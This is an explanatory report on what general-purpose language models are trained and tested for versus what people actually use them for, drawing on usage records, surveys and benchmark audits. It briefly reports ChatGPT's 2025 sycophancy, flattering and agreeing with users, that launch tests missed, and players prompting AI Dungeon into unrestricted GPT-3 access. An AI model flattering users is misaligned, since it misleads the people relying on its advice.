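# Uses that general-purpose language models were not optimised for, and what pre-release tests miss

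## How models come to be used for things they were not optimised for

A general-purpose language model is a program that produces text and handles many kinds of task, with no single intended application. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some people use them to fix software, but more use them to write a letter, learn a subject, identify a rash or talk through a quarrel. The companies that build the models put most of their training effort and published testing into target domains, which are fields they deliberately train for and report results on, chiefly coding, mathematics and science. An untargeted use is one that was neither a main aim of the model's training nor a condition of its release at the time.

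Developers state their aims most plainly when they launch a model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported improvements in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving, as well as in mathematical and scientific reasoning. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, published the same month, listed computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Lists like these are indirect evidence of what a model was optimised for, because they record what a company chose to advertise, and most developers publish little about training.

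### From predicting text to following instructions

Training begins with pre-training, which uses large amounts of text. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) explains that a neural network takes in a passage one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The training procedure then adjusts the network slightly so that, in similar contexts, it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

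A network trained to predict text learns skills that nobody specified. The text includes recipes, court judgments, Python files and exam questions with their answers, and to predict all of these well, the network has to learn much of what determines their content. Murati (2022), writing as a senior executive at OpenAI, observed in *Language & Coding Creativity* that the company's 2020 model GPT-3 could write code, translate and classify information, although OpenAI had built it only to predict the next word.

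After pre-training, a network is awkward to use because it tends to continue an instruction instead of following it. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning loop. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. What the model learns depends heavily on where the ratings come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they come from people's preferences, often through a second network trained to predict them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model practises tasks whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests.

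### Why effort goes to answers a program can check

A program can check whether a maths answer matches the known result or whether a code patch passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models on automatically marked tasks, starts from that fact. If a program can mark the final answer, the trainer no longer has to demonstrate how to reach it. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. No person has to read the attempts, so the developer can repeat the process as often as its computers allow. Prose has never been as easy to mark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) noted that unit tests could grade its model's programs automatically, whereas evaluators of ordinary text relied on rules of thumb or human judges.

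The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to check: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the result of the check correlates closely with real quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only marked right or wrong. A competition maths problem with an answer key has the first four. Advice on whether to leave a job has hardly any, since sensible people disagree about the right answer and the consequences take years to arrive. Wei's own examples of tasks that are hard to check are an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet, which anyone can propose in a moment but nobody can assess for years.

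From this Wei derives a "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy it is to check the answers. This is too strong if taken literally, since Wei doesn't measure the proportion. Wei's supporting evidence is that AI has so far solved most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). This is a little circular because, as Wei also points out, a benchmark that was hard to score would have struggled to become popular. The law is more accurate as a description of where developers' effort has gone. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, called verifiability the most predictive feature, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. A month later Karpathy wrote, again on Willison's weblog, that verifiable rewards had become the major new stage of training that year, and gave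 maths and code puzzles as examples.

Models are also trained for uses whose results can't be checked objectively. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, which remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. Training for advice and prose therefore relies on a noisier and more expensive signal. The review adds that even an objective check usually captures a narrow notion of quality. For example, code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Training in other fields may also improve advice and prose, an effect called transfer, but experiments are needed to determine how much.

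### What developers check before release

A pre-release evaluation is any test that a developer or outside tester runs on a model before the public can use it. OpenAI described its own routine in May 2025, while explaining why it had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model:

- Benchmarks, or "offline evaluations", cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be to its users.
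- In hands-on testing, experienced staff spend a long time with the new model and judge how it behaves. The company's informal name for this is "vibe checks".
- Safety tests mostly concern harm that a malicious user could do, with some questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The most capable models also go through tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and through red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour on purpose.
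- Small live tests, or A/B tests, give the new version to a small number of users. The company then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

These checks differed in how much they affected release. Failing a safety test could stop a launch, while measurements of deception and hallucination (the model's production of false statements) were used more to track progress. A model can therefore be tested for a use without having to pass that test before release.

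Benchmarks can also lack construct validity, meaning that they may not measure the ability their makers say they measure. A multiple-choice medical exam may test knowledge of medicine but reveal little about whether a worried parent would get usable advice. Graders can score open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria usually written by experts, but this works only if the experts think of the right criteria. Live tests come closest to ordinary use, but they mainly measure what users like. Developers get large-scale usage records only after release, when they can sort logged conversations by topic to see what people ask the model to do. As a result, pre-deployment performance does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evaluation gap".

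### Untrained abilities, unplanned uses and untested uses

An ability nobody trained for, a use nobody planned for and a use nobody tested can occur separately, but people discussing surprising models tend to conflate them.

Language models can acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. The GPT-3 models were all trained to predict the next word, yet the largest could usually add three-digit numbers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collects figures showing that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) added such numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A model with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was correct 80% of the time.

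Unplanned uses come from how people build and use products. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, ran on a version of GPT-3 further trained for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject, which in effect gave them back-door access to GPT-3. This use would have been unplanned even if OpenAI had already known about every ability involved.

An evaluation programme can miss some aspect of a use even when the company planned and trained for that use. ChatGPT is designed for conversation, yet in April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test that specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

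Claims about what a developer trained for, planned and tested also need different evidence. Showing that nobody trained a model for an ability would ideally involve checking the training data, which outsiders seldom see. A dated statement from the developer can establish what it planned. The system card is usually the best source on testing, but a missing result shows only that the developer did not publish one.

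### Web pages from GPT-3, exam passes from GPT-4

Coding is now the most heavily targeted domain, but it was once an untargeted use. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020 and began admitting selected people to a private beta in July. It wanted outside developers to help it explore what the model could do, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s article of that month, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. One of them, the web developer Sharif Shameem, typed descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon" and got back working page layouts. *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm*, published that summer in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, reports that the layouts were in JSX, a form of JavaScript for laying out pages, and that Shameem soon had the model producing functioning apps. The games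 programmer John Carmack called the discovery that GPT-3 could write code "almost accidental".

OpenAI knew before release that GPT-3 could program a little, but users showed how far that ability went and what it was good for. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) records a conference account by Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research and later co-founded Anthropic. During training, the company found that GPT-3 could write Python and speak Italian, neither of which it had anticipated. It learned about the JavaScript websites from a user's tweet. Amodei said that you have to "deploy it to a million people" before you discover some of what a model can do. Chen and colleagues, at OpenAI, likewise report that their early investigation of GPT-3 found it could write simple Python programs. They say they collected their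 own training code from 54 million public repositories in May 2020, two months before the beta.

Chen and colleagues at the company then trained GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python to produce Codex, whose descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. They wrote 164 new problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt, while a GPT model of the same size (12 billion parameters) without the extra code training solved none. That second result is surprising given the demonstrations of 2020. The beta model was far larger, which may explain some of the difference, and people post the demonstrations that worked.

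Casares, Loe and colleagues (2022) wrote in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* that people who report untrained abilities usually cherry-pick the tasks, use the best prompts and read the answers leniently. When ordinary people wrote the prompts, GPT-3 showed limited understanding of what they wanted. That finding is about the models of its time, but an expert may still be able to extract an ability that most users never get from the model.

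A later test in medicine produced much stronger results. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023), researchers from Microsoft and OpenAI, gave GPT-4 official practice questions for the three-part US medical licensing examination. They describe GPT-4 as a general-purpose model without specialised medical training. Candidates need roughly 60% correct to pass.

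| Practice material, with five worked examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (2,173 questions) | 86.65% | 53.61% |
| Sample exam (376 questions) | 86.70% | 58.78% |

Without the worked examples, GPT-4 still scored about 84% on both. It had no specialised medical training, but its general training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed, was so large that it almost certainly included a great deal of medicine. The score also reflects more than medical skill. About 14% of the self-assessment questions referred to a photograph, chart or other media that the text-only model never received, and it answered some 70% of those correctly anyway. Nori and colleagues found that it did so partly by reasoning from the remaining text and partly by test-taking strategy. Nobody had specifically trained GPT-4 for these exams, but researchers tested it on them almost as soon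 as it came out. Those tests did not cover use by actual patients.

### What follows from open-ended input

Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave a general reason to expect such episodes. Developers can forecast very precisely how well a model will predict text on average. Bowman notes that OpenAI did this for GPT-4 using small models that together took about 0.1% of the final model's resources. But the average is a poor guide to any particular skill. Because a language model accepts any input on any subject, whole areas of competence can also stay unknown until someone happens to enter a prompt that requires them.

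To illustrate the point, Ganguli and colleagues had language models predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they thought nobody should give a language model. They gave models of increasing size descriptions drawn from a set of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63% accuracy, against 66% for COMPAS, the risk-scoring software already in question there. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's false alarms were 2.21 times as frequent for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Both the predictive ability and the bias emerged with scale, although the models had not been trained for this task.

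The experiment does not quite show that such behaviour is impossible to foresee, because the researchers thought of the task and tested it in the ordinary way. A developer could have done the same, but no developer can think of every task. Bowman's history of GPT-3 is better evidence that such behaviour cannot be foreseen, because it concerns abilities that experts would have been glad to find. Researchers apparently noticed only after training that the model could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Several months after its public deployment, they discovered that it solved hard problems better when it wrote out its reasoning.

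In March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Ganguli's co-authors, wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang". In the passage, which Willison quotes, Clark said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what the model could do at release, and that everyone would find out together over the following years. He said the extent of possible misuse and harm was also unknown.

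### Blind spots, degrees and dates

In the strict sense, a blind spot is a use or behaviour that matters after release but that pre-release evaluation could not have detected. Many writers use the phrase more loosely. The statistics blog post *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (Jessica, 2025) applied it to what language-model evaluation misses. OpenAI applied it to the sycophancy that its metrics missed in 2025, although some of its hands-on testers had felt that something was off. The strict sense distinguishes a behaviour on which the tests gave no information from a warning that managers overrode.

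"Not optimised for" is a matter of degree. A subject may occur only in the pre-training text, or it may also come up in the conversations that human raters judge. The developer may measure it and publish a score, hold back a release because of it, or build a checkable training task around it. Coding has moved from nearly the bottom of that scale in 2020 to the top, and health questions have moved up too. In 2023, Nori and colleagues described GPT-4 as a model without medical specialisation, whereas OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading rubrics. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" before that spring but would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. A study of GPT-4's health answers in 2023 therefore concerns an untargeted use, which may not be true of a study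 that puts the same questions to GPT-6 Astra.

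## Records and surveys of what people use the models for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of what people ask a language model. The team, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, randomly selected one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used a language model to sort the messages by topic. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, information seeking or writing. Computer programming, which takes up much of a typical launch page, accounted for 4.2%.

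### How OpenAI sorted a million messages

No person read the messages. One program removed names and other identifying details. Then GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, read each message along with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation and assigned it to one of 24 categories. The earlier messages gave context for ones like "10 more", which mean nothing alone. To check the sorting, the researchers ran the same instructions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share, and found that the model's choices correlated highly with those of human readers. But the categories describe what a user was trying to do, which neither the model nor the human readers could observe directly.

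The 24 categories fall into seven broader topics. Practical guidance, at about 29% of messages, is advice fitted to the person asking, while information seeking covers facts that would be the same for everyone. For example, a training plan for a particular runner is guidance, and the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are information. Within practical guidance, tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of all messages and how-to advice 8.5%. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they had supplied. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play 0.4%.

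The model also labelled each message as probably part of someone's job ("rewrite this HR complaint") or not ("does ice reduce pimples?"). Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages grew from 213 million a day to 716 million, while non-work messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1,911 million. The earliest users' habits shifted at almost the same rate as everyone else's, so new users were not the main reason for the change.

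The sorted sample covers only consumer accounts, which excludes business, enterprise and education plans. Chatterji and colleagues also dropped users who gave their age as under 18, were not logged in, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, along with deleted conversations and closed or banned accounts. Without business accounts, the sample understates how much people use the models for work, and without minors it probably understates homework. The effect of the opt-outs is harder to guess, though people with something private to discuss have an obvious reason to opt out or delete the conversation.

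ChatGPT's records leave out programmers' use of coding tools that call OpenAI models through the API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Technical help, the topic that includes programming, fell from 12% of messages to around 5% in the year to July 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest this may be because programmers moved to such tools. The 4.2% is therefore programming's share of consumer ChatGPT use, not of all language-model use.

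### The figures for 2026

OpenAI has since turned the exercise into a regular release called Signals. The version of 26 October 2026 covers a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of its spreadsheets. Practical guidance has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025. The sorting instructions are the same as in the 2025 study, which ought to make the two sets of figures easy to join. They don't join well, as the shares of consumer messages show:

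| | 2025 study, July 2024 to July 2025 | Signals, July 2024 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | steady at about 29% | 26.1% to 28.1% |
| Writing | 36% to 24% | 34.1% to 21.4% |
| Technical help | 12% to about 5% | 13.5% to 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2% to just over 7% | 2.0% to 8.8% |
| Related to work | 47% to 27% (June to June) | 51.6% to 32.2% |

The two sources show every large change going in the same direction, but they give different starting points for the same product in the same summer. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes a similar problem with information seeking, which now has about as large a share as writing but has risen by less than the earlier data indicated. Combining the two series would show work use rising from 27% in June 2025 to 32.2%, but that rise could be due entirely to the change of sample. One difference in the sampling rules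 is that Signals includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, whereas the 2025 study removed people who said they were younger and kept those who gave no age.

Signals still excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's separate coding agent, so OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

### Why Claude's records look more technical

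Anthropic publishes usage records as the Anthropic Economic Index, and coding makes up a much larger share of use there. The Decoder reports that coding was 35% of use on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, in February 2026, and that coding was shifting towards the API. In the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) puts computer and mathematical occupations at roughly 30% of usage.

That edition also sorts conversations by what the user came away with. In ordinary chat and in Cowork, a product for longer delegated tasks, explanations were the most common result (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, compared with the 30% classed as computer work by occupation. Part of this gap probably comes from the sorting method, because a conversation in which Claude explains a bug counts as computer work by occupation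 but as an explanation by output.

Definitions also explain some of the gap between Claude and ChatGPT. When Chatterji and colleagues compared their 4.2% with an earlier Anthropic figure of 33%, they noted that Anthropic had counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task. A fairer ChatGPT figure is technical help as a share of work messages, which was just over 10% in July 2025. The remaining threefold gap is most likely due to differences in who uses each product. Women made up only 12% of respondents in a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, while Rijo reports that people with typically feminine first names sent 51.8% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026. Anthropic's survey doesn't represent all Claude users, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

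ChatGPT's records deserve more weight than Claude's as evidence of what most people do. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025. But people also use Claude for personal matters, which account for about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends, when conversations shift from business letters and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

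The mix of uses looks different when measured by computing instead of by number of conversations. Among work conversations, Anthropic found that building an app used more than three times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. One app therefore takes as much processing as about fifteen explanations. Coding can account for a large share of computing even when it is a small share of requests, which may be one reason model developers' priorities look odd to users.

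Outsiders can't easily study what people use the models for, because the companies hold the records. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the analyses companies publish often answer the companies' own questions, and that the public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, but its staff still collected the data for them.

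### How much of it is about health

Recent figures for health run from 5% to 49%, and most of the spread comes from counting different things.

The lowest estimate of the share of messages about health is OpenAI's own, from January 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* reports it as more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide. It also reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or some 200 million people, sends a health question in a given week.

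The other figures come from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which a panel of Americans agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations. The published totals cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations between July 2025 and June 2026. A language model assigned each conversation a main subject from a list of 28, and health and medicine was the most common, at 10.2%. A classifier that checked every conversation for health content, counting emotional support as health, found it in 22%. Over the year, 49% of the people had at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject.

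These findings do not contradict each other. A conversation about a work rota that turns to the user's insomnia would not count toward the 10.2% but may well count toward the 22%. The Rutgers study counts conversations, whereas OpenAI counts messages, and it covers only one country, where people have particular reasons to avoid paying for a doctor. Its participants volunteered, so they may differ from other users in ways that nobody has measured. The study is still a useful check on OpenAI's figures because the researchers chose the categories themselves. Emotional support made up a fifth of the health conversations, or about 4.4% of all conversations. That is more than double the 1.9% of messages that OpenAI classified as relationships and personal reflection, although the categories only partly overlap.

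Becker's Hospital Review also cites a finding that seven in ten health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours, and takes this as a sign of demand when doctors' offices are closed. But a clinic that opens 40 hours a week is closed for 76% of the week, so questions spread evenly around the clock would give much the same result. The Rutgers data are better evidence of this demand, since they show health's share of conversations peaking at about one in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning.

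### What surveys pick up

Surveys can reach people whom the companies' records leave out. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93% of the whole group had at least one strong friendship in person. A single survey can't show whether lonely people turn to chatbots or chatbots make people lonelier. According to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), Gallup worked with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and questioned people online. The survey therefore probably misses young people without much internet access.

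Gallup's 33% and OpenAI's 1.9% can both be right, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of messages. If a student sends ChatGPT 500 messages about homework and three about a break-up, a survey counts that student as one person who has asked for personal advice, but the break-up accounts for only 0.6% of the messages in the records. The populations also differ, since Gallup includes people from age 15 and OpenAI's sample starts at 18. A survey can also cover every chatbot a person uses.

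Younger people seem to use chatbots this way more than older people do. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* describes two surveys by the research institute RAND, which asked adolescents and young adults whether they went to chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. About 13% said yes in early 2025, and 19% in the later survey.

Survey estimates of "AI companionship" depend on how the question defines it, and the wording matters about as much as the respondents' age. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports 2026 Pew Research Center figures showing that 4% of US adults use chatbots for company and 10% for emotional support or advice, rising to 20% among those under 30 for support or advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have "social interactions" with general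 chatbots such as ChatGPT. That phrase is loose, and the centre applies the label "AI companion users" to anyone who has used a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes. Another Gallup-linked survey, summarised in EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work*, found that 23% of Americans aged 18 to 28 had used AI as a friend.

Surveys show change better when the question stays the same. The health policy organisation KFF found that 29% of Americans used AI at least monthly for health information and advice in 2026, up from 17% in 2024, according to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. Of these users, 56% were confident that they could tell true health information from false. Usage records don't show this confidence, which affects how much damage a wrong answer can do.

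In surveys, people misremember or tidy up what they do. Anthropic's linked survey allows a rare comparison of answers with behaviour, because it matched about 9,700 respondents to samples of up to 20 of their own sessions. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's usage-based measure for their occupation suggests. Anthropic points out that they may not be exaggerating, since few people perform every task in their occupation and the survey reached heavier users.

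Public posts are a worse guide than usage records or surveys. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate, compiled by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, that ranked therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. They think the sample was unrepresentative, which seems plausible because people are much more likely to post about a chatbot helping them through a divorce than about having it shorten an email.

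### From shares to counts

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume small percentages become large numbers:

- Relationships and personal reflection: 1.9% of 2.5 billion is 47.5 million messages a day.
- Computer programming: 4.2% of 2.5 billion is 105 million messages a day.

A topic that makes up a very small share of use can still involve tens of millions of messages a day. A developer that tested only the topics with the largest shares would miss it.

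These figures are rough, and using the exact count for late June 2025, 2,627 million, would raise both by about 5%. A bigger problem is that the percentages are averages over roughly a year in which habits were changing. Technical help, which covers programming, calculation and data analysis, averaged 7.6% over that period but had dropped to around 5% by July 2025. If programming's share of technical help stayed the same, its daily number was nearer 70 million than 105 million. Self-expression, the topic that includes relationships, was growing, so 47.5 million is more likely too low than too high. Both figures also rely on people outside the sample, including those under 18, asking for the same mix of things as the people in it.

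The number of messages doesn't show how many people sent them. If everyone who raised a personal problem sent ten messages about it, 47.5 million messages would come from 4.75 million people. The real number of messages per problem is unknown and probably varies a lot. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected complete histories from volunteers and found an average of 6.0 turns per conversation, against 1.7 and 2.6 in two comparison datasets. The average conversation lasted 16.6 hours, which suggests that people leave one open and come back to it. The volunteers had each had at least 100 conversations, so they were heavier users than most. But their complete histories can show whether someone has been returning to the same worry for a month, which a classifier given ten earlier messages can't detect.

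Neither 47.5 million nor 105 million measures what is at stake in the messages. In the first figure, a request for help wording an apology counts the same as a description of a violent partner, and in the second, a student's exercise counts the same as a change to a hospital's booking system. To estimate harm or benefit, one would also have to know how often the answers are wrong, how often people act on them, and what they would have done otherwise.

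The closest measure of outcomes in OpenAI's records is a classifier that detects signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. Self-expression had the highest ratio, with more than seven exchanges rated good for every one rated bad, compared with 2.7 for technical help. A programmer whose program doesn't run complains in the next message, but someone who gets bad advice about a marriage may well thank the chatbot for it, so these ratios don't establish that ChatGPT was better at relationships than at code.

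## Audits of what is tested before release

Developers' launch pages emphasise coding, mathematics and science, while people mostly ask the models for guidance, information and help with writing. But launch pages are advertisements, and a company may test far more than it advertises, so researchers have counted what benchmarks and release documents contain.

### Agent benchmarks and the US workforce

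*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit. It compares 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with the Occupational Information Network, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Agents are models that work through a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Wang and colleagues included a benchmark only if the model had to act, observe the result and act again, and if at least some of the tasks resembled real work. This excluded ordinary question-and-answer tests, including medical exams, so a field that looks empty in the audit may have plenty of simpler tests, as they acknowledge.

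Benchmark tasks and government job descriptions use different vocabularies. The education company DeepLearning.AI gives an example in *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*: a benchmark might ask a model to "implement bubble sort", which the database would describe as writing and maintaining computer programs. Wang and colleagues used a language model to translate:

1. They arranged the database into two trees. One divides work by field, from 23 job families (such as legal work) down to 5,806 duties that involve a computer. The other divides it by skill, from four broad kinds of activity down to 41 specific ones.
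2. They drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when further batches added almost nothing new. This left 10,288 tasks.
3. They gave GPT-5 each task along with the trees and asked for every branch that the task involved.
4. They used official statistics to total the workers and pay in each field, and compared these with the number of tasks.

The sampling in the second step gives small benchmarks more weight than counting every task equally would. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop hold 68% of the 72,342 tasks but supply only 14% of the sample. That seems reasonable, since WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks overlap in what they test, but it means the results describe the 10,288 sampled tasks rather than all 72,342.

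The first result is coverage, which Wang and colleagues define as:

coverage = distinct branches that at least one task involves ÷ all branches in the tree

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, covered 47.8% of the field tree (11 of 23 job families) with only 220 tasks. All 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the field tree (13 of 23) and 85.4% of the skill tree (35 of 41). Coverage is an easy standard to meet because one task is enough to cover a family, so Wang and colleagues also counted the tasks in each field.

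Both results depend on GPT-5 having sorted the tasks correctly, and the paper gives two different accounts of how people checked this. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for fields and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. These may be two separate rounds. In both, the error rate is around one in ten, which is too low to create a large gap by itself unless the errors mostly favour one field. They could favour computing. One disputed task, building a music recommendation system, could count as media work or as computing, and most of the disputes came from two benchmarks, including ColBench, the largest in the sample.

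### How far computing is over-represented

Computer and mathematical work accounted for 8,622 of the 19,179 matches between tasks and fields, or 45%. The 8,622 figure comes from the paper's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*. There are more matches than tasks because 77% of the tasks involve more than one field. If Wang and colleagues counted each task at most once per field, as their formula implies, about 84% of the sampled tasks involve some computer or mathematical work.

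Management received 1.4% of the matches, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. A lack of digital work does not explain these low shares. Wang and colleagues had a language model label each duty as digital or physical, and the digital share was 88% for management, 71% for architecture and engineering, and 70% for law.

An over-representation ratio divides a field's share of test items by its share of employment, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. Computing has 45.0% of test items, and Wang and colleagues put it at 7.6% of US employment, which gives a ratio of 5.9. Their chart shows 5.2 million computing workers and 11 million managers. Using the same employment total, management would have about 16% of employment and a ratio of 0.09.

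The 7.6% is hard to explain, however. It would make the whole workforce about 68 million people, less than half its actual size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) puts computing at 3.4%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for May 2024, the year of the paper's data, is the same. Perhaps the 7.6% is a share of digital work only, which the paper measures separately, but Wang and colleagues don't say so. The official shares make computing look even more over-represented:

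| Field | Share of benchmark matches | Share of US employment, May 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45.0% | 3.4% | 13.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.41 |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.38 |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.2% | 0.19 |

The figure for management is also uncertain. DeepLearning.AI reads 676 management examples from the same chart, which would be 3.5% of the matches rather than the 1.4% given in the text. A comparison per worker avoids the problem with the workforce total. Computing has about 1,660 matches per million workers, while management has 61 if the chart is right or 24 if the text is. Computing therefore gets between 27 and 68 times as much testing per worker, a large imbalance whichever figure is right.

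The tasks are also spread unevenly across the skill tree. They cluster in "getting information" and "working with computers", which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each job by how much the skill matters in it. Very few involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs and nearly all of teaching. The Decoder notes that some skills, such as guiding and motivating subordinates, have no tasks.

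Outside computing, business and office work, the test tasks are also short. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by dividing agents' recorded attempts into their smallest meaningful steps, and found that in most fields few tasks took more than six steps. A field can therefore have tests without any that resemble several hours of work.

Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", meaning that people build benchmarks from tasks whose instructions are easy to write and whose answers are easy to check. Developers have the same reason to train on code and mathematics, so the explanation is plausible. But Wang and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of tasks and did not ask the people who built the benchmarks.

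### Common uses and the benchmarks in release notes

Developers may not run every existing benchmark before a release, so Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, began with the benchmarks that developers cite. They found 19 different benchmarks in the release notes and technical documents of recent models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, xAI, Alibaba, Meta and Anthropic.

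To list the uses, the researchers took job tasks from a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers, chose those that ChatGPT could speed up most, and grouped them into six capabilities. They then checked the grouping against the 100 most common work tasks in about four million Claude prompts. Those 100 tasks made up just over half of the prompts.

| Capability | Weight among the top 100 tasks | Benchmarks in the release notes |
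|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Several, including SWE-bench Verified |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generation (drafting, ideas) | 25.5% | None, though a wider search found two |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | Several, including SimpleQA |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | FACTS Grounding and MRCR |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | None |

The weights add up to more than 100% because one task can need several capabilities. They also come from Claude, whose users do much more technical work than ChatGPT's.

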